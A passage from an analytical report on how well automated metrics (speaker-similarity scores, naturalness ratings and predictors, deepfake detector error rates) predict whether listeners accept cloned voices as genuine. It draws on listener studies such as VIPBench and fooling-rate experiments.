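| Cosine similarity | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Detector EER | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| MOSNet, trained on 2018 contest | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| MOSNet, trained on 2019 spoofing data | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
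| Recogniser's word error rate | −0.18 / −0.13 | −0.14 / −0.26 | −0.65 / −0.45 | −0.73 / −0.59 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that the verification EER accounts for about 79% of the variation between entries in how similar English listeners found them. Good teams tend to do everything well, so any measure of quality might predict similarity, and in the first task the EER also tracked naturalness. In the second task, however, the EER correlated very strongly with English listeners' similarity ratings (0.90) but only weakly with their naturalness ratings (0.34), so it was evidently measuring something closer to identity than to general quality.

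The contest was also an easy test, because the entries varied so much. In the first task, average cosine scores ran from 0.45 to 0.98. The verification system accepted none of the clips from two entries and all of those from five others. The organisers had also picked English speakers who were easy to tell apart by speaking rate, accent and pitch, so a failed conversion would sound like a clearly different person, which both people and software could detect.

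Present-day cloning systems are more like the best entries, where the agreement is harder to see. Listeners rated eight entries in the first task about as similar to their targets as real recordings were. Two entries outside this group had cosine scores of 0.97, higher than seven of the eight inside it. Within the group, EERs ranged from 37% to 52%. Das and colleagues suggest that the score can help rank entries that a listening test can't separate. That may be true for engineering purposes, but if people hear no difference between two systems, there is no evidence that the one with the higher score is more deceptive.

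The correlations also describe averages for whole systems, and they are lower for individual clips. Ahn and colleagues tested two verification models on single clips from the 2018 contest, and the models' scores correlated with listeners' ratings at only 0.51 and 0.44. Some of that drop comes from noisy ratings, since only one to eight people judged each pair.

### VIPBench: clones, real voices and 1,290 listeners

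*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the most detailed test on a recent cloning system. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard two recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. The speakers were 100 American celebrities, in groups of five matched for gender, age bracket and broad accent type. The researchers paired one fixed reference recording of each celebrity with 98 other recordings, making 9,800 pairs.

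Most of the comparison recordings (8,100) were morphs, which blend the cloned voices of two people in varying proportions. Others were real recordings or clones from Cartesia's Sonic 3, a commercial generator. The researchers made each clone from a different recording than the reference that listeners heard, so a clone couldn't benefit just from reproducing the sound of that reference.

| Recording compared with the reference | Listeners answering "same" |
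|---|---|
| Another part of the same real recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of a different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

Taken alone, the 59% might suggest that the clones often failed. But listeners also rejected 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were real and came from one person. A fairer measure is how far the clones moved listeners from the rate for different people towards the rate for the same person:

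(59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 33 / 43 ≈ 0.77

The clones' rate was about 77% of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for real pairs. The median rates in Barrington and colleagues' experiment (83.3% for clones, 100% for real pairs and 11.1% for different people) give 81%. The two studies used different generators and their raw clone rates were more than 20 points apart, but their results are close when each is measured against its own baselines. The raw rates probably differ because celebrities sound different from one interview to the next, which makes even genuine pairs hard to match.

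Individual clones also varied widely around that average. For 26% of the same-person clones, most listeners thought they were hearing someone else, and for another 16%, listeners were evenly split. Some clones convinced everyone who judged them. An evaluator who tests only a handful of voices could therefore easily overestimate or underestimate how convincing the clones are.

Tang and Groh then tested whether the scores from eleven models, six of them speaker-verification models, predicted the share of "same" answers for each pair. Of those six, Resemblyzer, an older model, did best with a correlation of 0.656, and the other five ranged from 0.597 to 0.646. Resemblyzer's score therefore explained 43% of the variation in listeners' answers across pairs (0.656² = 0.430). Because listeners disagree partly by chance, no score could explain all of that variation. Tang and Groh compared random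 halves of the listeners to estimate the most that any score could explain, called the noise ceiling, at 70.5%. Resemblyzer reached 61% of that ceiling (0.430 / 0.705).

Resemblyzer predicted the majority's judgment slightly better than a typical listener did. It agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, while individual listeners agreed with the majority of the other listeners 73% of the time on average.

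However, the 0.656 correlation covers all kinds of pairs, and much of the agreement reflects the easy distinction between same and different people. On real recordings alone, where that distinction is clearest, the correlation was 0.859. Among clones of the right person, it was only 0.513, about 45% of the noise ceiling for those pairs, and the weakest verification model, RawNet3, had a correlation of 0.336. The correlation among clones is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know which clones people would accept.

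General-purpose speech models did worse still. These models learn from large amounts of speech without speaker labels, and each of their many layers produces its own embedding. The four that Tang and Groh tested reached correlations between 0.46 and 0.51 at their best layer, always one of the first two, but only between 0.03 and 0.27 at the last layer. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with ratings of real Japanese and English speakers and also found that agreement often fell in deeper layers, especially in models adapted to recognise words. A similarity score from such a model is therefore close to uninterpretable unless the report names the layer.

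### Does a score mean the same for a clone as for a real voice?

An evaluator might try to turn scores into expected same-speaker rates by using real recordings, which are easy to get. Tang and Groh tested this shortcut. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the 900 real pairs,

predicted share of "same" answers = β₀ + β₁ × similarity score

and then used that line to predict answers for the 8,900 pairs containing a clone or morph. For every model, the line from real voices predicted worse than a line fitted to the synthetic pairs. With Resemblyzer, it explained 30% of the variation in answers, compared with 38% for the line fitted to synthetic speech.

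The real-voice line was too steep for synthetic voices, by a factor of 1.29 for Resemblyzer and between 1.13 and 1.64 across the six verification models. With a factor of 1.29, a score increase that adds ten "same" answers per hundred for synthetic voices would add about thirteen for real ones. The line therefore predicted too many "same" answers at the high end of the scale. Evaluators who convert scores into acceptance rates this way will tend to overstate how often people accept the best-scoring clones.

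This result may not apply to ordinary clones, because morphs made up 91% of the synthetic pairs, and a blend of two people is an odd thing to match to either of them. The researchers also ran a smaller test without morphs, using ten new speakers and clones from a second generator, CosyVoice 2. The real-voice line was again too steep for all six verification models, by factors of 1.40 to 1.98, but 60 pairs were too few to rule out no difference. Ordinary clones seem likely to show the same pattern, though its size could vary between generators.

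Verification models and people also differ in which voices they judge to be the same speaker. TitaNet could separate clones of the right person from clones of other people with an error rate of 3.0%. Listeners answered "different" to 41% of the clones of the right person and "same" to 27% of the clones of someone else. The clones evidently preserved features that the software could use to identify a speaker, but these were not enough to convince many listeners.

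### A more accurate verifier need not agree better with listeners

Researchers who want an automated substitute for human listeners usually pick the model that makes the fewest verification errors. To test this practice, Chen and colleagues trained models using all 35 combinations of five model designs and seven training objectives, three times each. They measured each model's equal error rate (EER) on a standard set of real recordings and its agreement with the ratings Ahn and colleagues had collected.

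"EER" means something different here, and confusing the two uses would reverse the conclusion. In the 2020 contest, a high EER meant a successful imitation. Chen and colleagues calculated EER only from real recordings, so a low value means that the verification model is accurate. Listeners in the contest found conversions more similar to the target when the verification system confused the two. That result is compatible with a finding that more accurate systems don't agree better with listeners.

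Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.07, indistinguishable from zero, between the EER and agreement with listeners across the 35 combinations. But agreement depended strongly on the training objective. With the ECAPA-TDNN design, switching from a common classification objective to a prototypical one raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.41 while the EER stayed at 1.47%. Across all five designs, agreement was between 0.40 and 0.50 with prototypical objectives and between 0.08 and 0.30 with classification objectives.

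The researchers connect this to how widely a model spreads speakers through its embedding space. They averaged each speaker's embeddings into a single point and measured the variance of the points along each independent direction. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two directions with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 2. If one has a variance of 9 and the other a variance of 1, it is 100 / 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Models with a lower effective dimensionality agreed much better with listeners (rank correlation −0.95). Chen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people's judgments of voice similarity also depend on only a few dimensions.

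They then tested whether the size of the embeddings affected agreement by retraining the objective that had agreed least with listeners, first with 192 numbers per recording and then with progressively fewer. With only three numbers, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74, while the EER rose from 1.6% to 20.5%, close to the human error rate of 17.7%. Agreement improved partly because the model lost the ability to make distinctions that listeners can't make. This isn't yet a reliable way to produce a better score, since another objective failed to train properly in two of three attempts at that size.

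Chen and colleagues used only pairs of real recordings from different people. Including same-speaker pairs would have let models score well just by recognising identity, since a label recording only whether the speaker was the same has a rank correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. Using only different-speaker pairs limits the experiment's relevance to misuse evaluations, because an evaluator needs to know whether a clone sounds like its source, not how alike two different people sound.

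VIPBench can test how far the finding generalizes. The table gives Tang and Groh's figures for each verification model's EER on real recordings and its correlation with listeners' judgments on different kinds of pairs.

| Model | EER on real recordings | All pairs | Real recordings of different people | Clones of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | 12.0% | 0.656 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
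| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.6% | 0.646 | 0.365 | 0.453 |
| TitaNet | 1.6% | 0.638 | 0.409 | 0.498 |
| WeSpeaker | 1.5% | 0.627 | 0.375 | 0.407 |
| RawNet3 | 1.9% | 0.617 | 0.386 | 0.336 |
| x-vector | 11.1% | 0.597 | 0.472 | 0.451 |

For real recordings of different people, the two least accurate verification models agree best with listeners, which fits Chen and colleagues' result. They are also the only two of the six trained without a classification margin. For clones, Resemblyzer still agrees best with listeners, but TitaNet is close behind with a far lower EER, and the x-vector model is level with ECAPA-TDNN. Verification accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model in either case, but that doesn't mean an inaccurate model is better.

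A more obvious remedy is to train the model directly on human ratings. When Ahn and colleagues did this, ECAPA-TDNN's correlation with listeners rose from 0.768 to 0.829 on new speakers. It also rose from 0.512 to 0.562 on converted speech from the 2018 contest, even though the rated recordings used for training were all real. The gain is modest, and the ratings weren't entirely naive, because the researchers gave feedback to raters whose error rates were far from the average and asked them to try again.

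### Earlier findings on similar voices

Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether software scores match people's judgments of voice similarity. Gerlach, McDougall and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the relationship between voice similarity estimates*, had 106 listeners rate pairs drawn from ten speakers with the same southern British accent. The ratings rose with an automatic system's scores, more strongly for English listeners than for German ones. That system used phonetic features chosen for their relevance to human hearing, so the result may not hold for ordinary embeddings.

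Liu, Babel and Zhu reached a more negative conclusion in *A comparison of voice similarity*, which used seven modern verification models and recordings of 17 women who spoke Cantonese and English. Scores and human judgments rose together overall, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis allowed each pair of speakers its own baseline. The researchers infer that models and people agree about large differences between voices but not about fine phonetic detail.

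The study's design may have made that result hard to avoid. The rating task appears to have used one short clip per speaker, so each model produced only one score per pair at that clip length. After the analysis removes differences between pairs, the remaining variation is mostly disagreement among listeners who heard the same two clips, which no similarity score could predict. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models miss fine differences. A better test would use many clips from each speaker, with a separate score and several human judgments for every combination of clips.

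### What embeddings capture and what they miss

Carbonneau and colleagues tested more directly what embeddings contain. They took embeddings from seven verification models and tried to predict measured features of the original recordings from them. The embeddings predicted average pitch and several aspects of timbre well, but did poorly on speaking rate, how long a person holds voiced sounds, and how much pitch and loudness vary. The older x-vector model retained more information about this second group of features than newer, more accurate models did, which may help explain why it agrees relatively well with listeners about different speakers.

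Rhythm does distinguish people. The researchers built a measure called U3D, which compares recordings by how long different kinds of sound and silence last. The average distance was 2.2 between two random halves of one person's recordings and 18.4 between people with nearly the same speaking rate. They didn't test U3D on listeners, so these results don't show whether people rely on rhythm to recognize a speaker.

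Accent can cause a similar problem. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners found clones of the accented speakers less similar to their originals than clones of the standard speakers, and the difference was reliable for two of the three systems. They also found the clones easier to understand than the original speech, especially for accented speakers. Both results would make sense if cloning had weakened the accents.

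In three of five embedding models, accented speakers were significantly further from their clones than standard speakers were from theirs. But accented speakers' real recordings also varied more among themselves, and when Yang and colleagues subtracted that variation, the difference vanished in all five models. The adjustment was reasonable, but it removed the difference that listeners heard. The two groups' recordings came from separate collections, so accent may not have been the only difference between them.

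Carbonneau and colleagues also measured how far recording length, noise and tonal balance can distort the score. They divided real recordings of one person into two groups and treated one group as if it were synthetic. With random groups, the EER was about 50%, as it should be for a single voice. Separating the shorter recordings from the longer ones lowered it to between 30% and 39%, depending on the model. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered it to between 15% and 38%. In a real evaluation, a difference in length or noise between the real and synthetic recordings could therefore make an excellent clone look mediocre.

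Changing the balance of high and low frequencies affected Resemblyzer, the model that agreed best with listeners in VIPBench, especially severely. Its EER fell from 50% to 7% with one common filter and to 1% with the reverse filter, although neither changes who a person seems to be. When the researchers matched the frequency balance of the two groups, the EER returned to 50%. A model that agrees well with listeners on one set of recordings may therefore be unreliable on another set with different sound quality.

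These errors can also raise a clone's score. If a generator copies the hiss and room sound of its reference recording along with the voice, the clone may score higher against that recording than a real clip of the same person from another day would. That could be one reason some clones outscore genuine recordings.

### Using the score in an evaluation

An evaluator should choose a verification model by how well its scores match people's judgments of clones. The VIPBench judgments are public, so anyone can check a candidate model against them. Reporting scores from a second model with a different training objective is an easy safeguard. Neither model should be one that the generator's developer used as a training reward. If the two models rank the clones differently, the ranking reflects the choice of model more than the risk.

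Every report should also give baseline scores from the same model for real recordings of the same people and for different people with similar voices. Without these baselines, even a very high score can mean little. Across all the pairs in VIPBench, the x-vector model's average score works out at about 0.95, yet listeners answered "same" only 40% of the time. The real recordings and the clones should have similar lengths, noise levels and frequency balance, and ideally the same words. The evaluator should publish the baselines beside the clone scores, not just the difference between them, because subtraction hid the accent effect in Yang and colleagues' study.

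Suppose that clones average 0.62 against real recordings of the people they imitate, while pairs of real recordings average 0.70 for the same person and 0.15 for different people. The clones' average is then 85% of the way from the different-person average to the same-person average (0.47 out of 0.55), but listeners' "same person" answers may not follow the same proportion. To find out, the evaluator has to play listeners a sample of the clones, along with both kinds of real pair, and fit a curve from the scores to the share of "same" answers. The curve can then give rough estimates for untested clones, provided that they come from the same generator and resemble the sample in language, accent and recording quality. The evaluator has to test a new sample for each new generator, because the relationship between scores and listeners' answers may change with the kinds of error that the generator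 makes.

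## Naturalness ratings: does speech that sounds good pass as human?

Similarity scores don't measure whether a clone sounds human, so evaluators mostly rely on naturalness ratings for that. Listeners watching for fakes tend to catch speech with poor ratings. Speech with good ratings may pass as human as often as real recordings do, or much less often, and you can't tell which from the rating alone. Many published ratings are software estimates, which can be good for clear speech read aloud but worthless for conversation.

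### How listeners rate speech

The grades in a MOS test depend heavily on which other clips the listeners hear. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took an older test of 187 systems, some of them natural speech, and had new listeners rate only the best half, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11. Nobody in the older test had given a 1 to any clip from those 11, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. People tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips, which is called range-equalising bias. The order of the 11 systems also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests.

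Comparing MOS values across papers is therefore unsafe. Researchers reported 4.53 for the generator Tacotron 2 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests used different listeners, sentences and configurations, but Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that stronger competitors account for some of the fall.

The wording of the question also matters. Cooper and Yamagishi asked listeners to grade overall quality and told them that every voice was computer-generated, although five of the top 11 systems were natural speech. A 5 in such a test can't mean that the listener thought the voice was human. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) describes naturalness as underspecified and advises researchers to make sure that listeners understand what they are rating in the same way the researchers do.

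In a comparative test (CMOS), listeners judge which of two clips is better and by how much, typically on a scale from −3 to 3. Developers often compare their system with real recordings, and a score of 0 then means that listeners thought the two equally good. The method picks up smaller differences than MOS does, but testing many systems against each other is slow, since ten systems make 45 pairs.

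In a MUSHRA test, which audio engineers designed for compressed sound, listeners score several versions of one sentence from 0 to 100 on a single page. One version is a real recording labelled as the reference. The others include an unlabelled copy of that recording and a deliberately poor version called the anchor. Under the standard rules, researchers discard the ratings of anyone who scores the unlabelled copy below 90 on more than 15% of items.

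Labelling the reference recording can distort MUSHRA scores. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) tested three generators in Hindi and Tamil. In Tamil, the open-source generator StyleTTS2 scored 71 and the real recordings scored 85. When other listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred StyleTTS2 (a CMOS of +0.24). The researchers attribute this to reference-matching bias, meaning that listeners mark speech down for differing from the labelled recording even when it sounds equally natural.

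### Good ratings, low fooling rates

The human fooling rate, the share of machine-made clips that listeners call human, leaves quality out of the question. Varadhan and colleagues recruited 135 native speakers of American English for their fooling-rate study and asked them to wear headphones in a quiet place. The researchers told listeners to attend to particular flaws, such as a robotic sound, flat delivery or odd pauses. The results therefore describe people who are listening hard for a fake. Each system received ratings from at least 30 people on 30 sentences. (The paper mentions ten systems but gives results for seven.)

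In the first experiment, five open-source systems cloned voices from three standard collections of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. The table gives the share of clips that listeners called human.

| System | LJSpeech | LibriTTS | LibriSpeech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 78.3% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| StyleTTS2 | 61.3% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| F5-TTS | 49.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 46.8% |
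| XTTS | 59.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 41.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
| VoiceCraft | 37.3% | 28.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% |

StyleTTS2's developers had reported a CMOS of +0.28 on LJSpeech, meaning that their listeners slightly preferred its output to the real recordings. In the fooling test, it scored 17 points below real speech from LJSpeech, even though its training data had included that collection. The two tests used different listeners, so the comparison is loose, but a preference for StyleTTS2 evidently didn't guarantee that people would take it for human.

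The second experiment used Expresso, a collection of conversational speech by professional actors, and added two commercial systems and MUSHRA scores. The last column is d′ against the real recordings, calculated from the published percentages.

| System | MUSHRA | Called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 85.37 | 71.49% | −0.02 |
| Real recordings | 74.78 | 70.68% | – |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 80.39 | 69.85% | 0.02 |
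| F5-TTS | 70.75 | 50.26% | 0.54 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 68.21 | 44.61% | 0.68 |
| XTTS | 76.58 | 41.80% | 0.75 |
| StyleTTS2 | 71.21 | 38.60% | 0.83 |
| VoiceCraft | 49.02 | 30.52% | 1.05 |

XTTS scored higher than real speech on MUSHRA, yet listeners called it human only 41.8% of the time, versus 70.7% for the real recordings. Its MUSHRA score was less than four points below ElevenLabs's, but its fooling rate was 28 percentage points lower, a gap that no one could have guessed from the MUSHRA scores alone.

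Varadhan and colleagues suggest that raters reward closeness to the reference and overlook subtle signs of synthesis. But XTTS scored higher than the real speech, and no system can match the reference better than the reference matches itself, so some raters must also have liked how XTTS sounded. A voice can be clear and pleasant and still sound "digital". When 15 listeners in a follow-up test ticked reasons for calling a clip machine-made, they chose "digital" voice quality for 36.1% of open-source clips and 6.9% of human ones.

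The rank correlation between MUSHRA scores and fooling rates measures how far the two columns agree. With n systems, and d the difference between a system's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The two rankings differ by two places for F5-TTS, GPT-SoVITS, XTTS and StyleTTS2 and agree for the other three systems, so Σd² is 16. That makes ρ 1 − 96/336, or about 0.71, over all seven systems, but only 1 − 96/120, or 0.20, over the five open-source ones. So most of the agreement comes from the gap between commercial and open-source products. Both commercial systems matched real speech in the fooling test and scored higher than it on MUSHRA.

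Neither correlation is strong evidence. With only seven systems, even 0.71 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The fooling rates for GPT-SoVITS and XTTS are less than three points apart, and each has a margin of error of about four points. If their order were reversed, the open-source correlation would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. The individual gaps are firmer evidence, particularly the one between XTTS and real speech.

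The *Audio Turing Test* (2025) found a similar result for Chinese speech. Listeners chose among three answers about whether a clip was human, and the best system reached a human-likeness score of 0.4, well below real speech. This contrasts sharply with the MOS results that developers had reported.

People can also prefer a voice that they find less human. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played pairs of clips in which an actor and one of six commercial systems spoke the same line. One group of listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and picked the system 19% of the time. Another group chose the voice they would rather talk to, and picked the system 36% of the time. This group picked Cartesia, the most popular system, 49% of the time, level with the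 actors. If a rating test doesn't define "natural", some listeners may rate voices by preference rather than by how human they sound.

### Software that predicts the rating

The MOS predictor UTMOS was trained on the results of the 187-system test that Cooper and Yamagishi later revisited. Its training data therefore include no generators newer than 2020, and the grades carry any biases from that test. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that training on such a wide range of quality helps a predictor recognise bad speech but does little to help it tell good systems apart. Yang and colleagues add that most predictors return a single number with no margin of error.

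Two large tests of UTMOS seem to contradict each other. For *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) collected 19,600 sets of ratings from 25 listeners. The clips covered ten English accents and came from 15 cloning systems and nine codecs, which compress real speech and rebuild it. Across systems, UTMOS scores correlated with naturalness ratings at 0.96.

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, had 200 listeners rate 20 open-source cloning systems on four kinds of speech: clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos, and children talking to a virtual tutor. The table gives each automated measure's rank correlation with the systems' average naturalness ratings.

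| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| DNSMOS | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| NISQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| SQUIM | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Speaker similarity (RawNet3) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Both results can be right because the correlation depends on the type of speech. Minixhofer and colleagues tested the same 20 systems on each type, and UTMOS was fairly useful on audiobooks but useless on YouTube speech. Huang and colleagues used only short clips of people reading aloud, which are much closer to UTMOS's training data.

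That still leaves a gap between correlations of 0.51 and 0.96 on two kinds of read speech. The fact that Huang's test was easier explains only a little of this gap. Its average ratings ran from 1.36 to 4.43, and the bottom three systems were heavily compressed codecs that almost any predictor would put near the bottom. But the published averages for the 15 cloning systems alone still give a correlation of about 0.93.

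The instructions may have mattered more. Huang and colleagues told listeners to consider noise as well as pronunciation and rhythm, and noise is probably among the easier things for software to detect. They also collected about 780 ratings per system, while Minixhofer and colleagues collected roughly 60 per system for each kind of speech, so chance affected Huang's averages less.

Across single clips, the correlation in Huang's data falls to 0.65, so UTMOS accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is chance, because only five listeners rated each clip. For judging whether one clip sounds natural, the relevant correlation is 0.65, not 0.96. The same listeners also rated how much each clip sounded like its target, and those ratings correlated with naturalness at only 0.31 across clips.

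The measures that held up on all four kinds of speech have something in common: each compares synthetic speech with real recordings. SQUIM, a MOS predictor, takes a real recording as a second input. TTSDS2 compares a whole set of synthetic clips with a set of real ones on features such as pitch and speaking rate. For each feature it measures the distance from the synthetic set to real speech and to artificial noise, and calculates

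score = 100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

A TTSDS2 score near 100 means that a set of clips closely resembles real speech. A predictor that uses only the clip has no reference for how children or YouTube guests normally sound, so it may count ordinary features of their speech as faults. Comparing clips with real recordings isn't enough by itself, however, since several older measures that also do this did badly. Because TTSDS2 works on whole sets, it can't assess a single clip.

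In Girard and colleagues' customer-service calls, when two systems spoke the same line, listeners were less likely to choose the one with the higher UTMOS score as more like a real person. The same was true of UTMOSv2, while NISQA scores had no relationship to listeners' choices. On all three metrics, the human actors had lower average scores than every synthetic system. The clips had passed through a simulated phone line, but the failures remained when the researchers scored the audio from before that step. The actors were improvising in conversation, so the result fits the poor correlations for YouTube speech.

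*Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) compared an automated quality score with people's ability to detect fakes, rather than with their opinions of a voice. The score was weighted 40% for speaker similarity, 40% for a measure of telephone sound quality and 20% for a measure of acoustic distance from the original. Eighty-five people heard a real clip and a synthetic copy and had to pick out the fake. They were right 88.2% of the time for the lowest-scoring group of fakes and 85.0% for the highest. With a difference of only about three percentage points, the score was of little use for predicting whether a fake would deceive people, though hearing the real version alongside made the task easy and may have left little room for quality to matter.

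### Noticing a flaw without suspecting a fake

A listener can hear that something is wrong with a voice and still not conclude that it is synthetic. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, participants rated fully synthetic clips an average of 1.15 points below authentic ones on a five-point quality scale, a large difference. But the passages they marked as artificial gave a sensitivity of only 0.43, and the panel's combined verdict was wrong for all five fully synthetic clips. The scoring again exaggerates the failure, because the verdict on a fully synthetic clip counted as correct only if the panel marked more than 70% of the recording. The panel marked at least part of every fully synthetic clip as artificial, and marked nothing in four of the five authentic ones.

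Malinka and colleagues demonstrate this better in another experiment, in which listeners had no warning. Thirty-one people played a trivia game with a narrator over voice messages, and one of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice. Twelve specialists had rated that message 3.0 out of 5, or "Fair". Nobody remarked on it during the game. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned poorer audio quality, but only one described anything that pointed to a fake. When the researchers then revealed that at least one message was synthetic, 84% of the players identified only the cloned one.

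Players could hear the clone's flaws but blamed a bad recording until someone gave them a reason to think otherwise. The experiment was small, with a single cloned message and mostly young players who had nothing at stake. One detection in 31 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about one in six. Still, a mediocre rating did not stop the clone from deceiving these listeners.

### When a low rating is reassuring

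Systems with low naturalness ratings also tend to fool fewer people when listeners are trying to spot fakes and the audio is clean. VoiceCraft had by far the lowest MUSHRA score in the fooling-rate study, and listeners caught it most often. Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, found the same with older generators. They analysed answers from 165 listeners who were asked to imagine guarding a bank against synthetic voices. In clean audio, listeners judged speech from two weaker generators to be human about 20% of the time, compared with about 80% for genuine speech and for the best generator.

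Background noise removed much of that protection. With restaurant noise added, people judged the weaker generators human about 45% of the time. They also accepted more of the genuine speech, about 90%. Taking these rounded figures at face value, d′ fell only from about 1.7 to 1.4:

clean: z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68

noisy: z(0.90) − z(0.45) = 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41

Listeners could still tell real voices from synthetic ones fairly well in restaurant noise, but they were more likely to call any voice human, perhaps because they attributed its flaws to the noise. Someone who takes a call in a noisy place is still at risk, because they have only one voice to judge and are more than twice as likely to accept a poor fake as they would be without the noise.

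A simulated poor mobile connection made people more likely to accept the weaker generators' speech as human, by about as much as the noise did. A badly disrupted internet call made people judge all speech less human, including the genuine recordings, and they were especially likely to reject the weaker generators. Poor audio therefore doesn't always help a fake, so an evaluator has to test the kind of connection over which people would hear it.

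Listeners can also detect synthetic speech over simulated phone audio. In Girard and colleagues' study, which used much newer generators, listeners chose the actor over the synthetic voice in 81% of trials. Comparing two versions is easier than judging one clip alone. In a paired test, the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ measures the listener's sensitivity and Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve below x. A share of 81% gives a d′ of about 1.24, and an unbiased listener with that sensitivity would be right about 73% of the time on single clips. However, the systems read out transcripts without the context of the conversation, which may have made them easier to spot, and they used stock voices instead of clones.

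A low naturalness rating can also reflect the speaker. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026), native English speakers rated recordings of Americans and of Japanese learners of English, all cleaned with the same software. Every speaker was human, but the Americans averaged 4.28 for naturalness and the learners 2.75. Asking how human-like the speech sounded narrowed the gap to 3.95 against 2.89. UTMOS scores were also lower for less proficient speakers.

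A perfect clone of one of those learners' voices would presumably also score about 2.75. An evaluator who took that score as a sign of weak synthesis would underestimate the risk that the clone would fool people who know how the learner speaks. The rating is informative only when compared with the same listeners' rating of that person's real recordings.

A low rating is good evidence that a synthetic voice won't fool people if the person's real recordings scored clearly higher, if listeners heard both over the kind of connection an impostor would use, and if the people at risk would be on their guard. If they wouldn't be on their guard, the trivia game is the closer comparison, and a voice rated "Fair" was good enough to fool people there. A voice with a high rating needs a fooling test whatever the conditions, because XTTS and ElevenLabs both had high ratings.

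## Detector scores: does speech that evades a detector also evade people?

Evading a detector is only weak evidence that a clone will fool people. In the closest comparison so far, listeners accepted 38% of the fakes that detectors missed and 31% of the fakes that detectors caught. Whether a clone gets past a detector depends largely on whether the detector trained on similar clips, which has little to do with how the clone sounds. A detector score does help predict whether a defence that uses that detector would stop the clone.

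### What a detector learns

Engineers train a detector on recordings labelled real or synthetic until its scores separate the two groups. The labels don't show which differences people can hear, so the detector may rely on faint traces left by a vocoder, or on something that isn't speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset used to build many detectors, the length of the silence at the start of a clip is a strong clue to its label. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2022), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, found that a detector that could use this silence got 95% of clips right, against 80% for people. When they removed the silence, a detector did about as well as people.

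Detectors that rely on vocoder traces also mistake real speech for fake, because modern noise-removal software can leave similar traces in a genuine recording. In *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark that runs detectors on many collections of audio, the detector labelled 82% of real speech cleaned with such software as fake. A listener would presumably just hear a clearer recording.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as an EER too. Here, the EER is the error rate at the cutoff where the share of real clips the detector flags equals the share of synthetic clips it misses. A high EER means that the generator's speech evades the detector.

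A single EER for many generators can hide one whose clips the detector often misses. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* that pooling gives more weight to generators with more clips. Suppose a detector misses 1% of 9,000 clips from old generators and 50% of 1,000 clips from a new one. Its overall miss rate is only 5.9%, because most of the clips come from the old generators.

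### The case for reading evasion as realism

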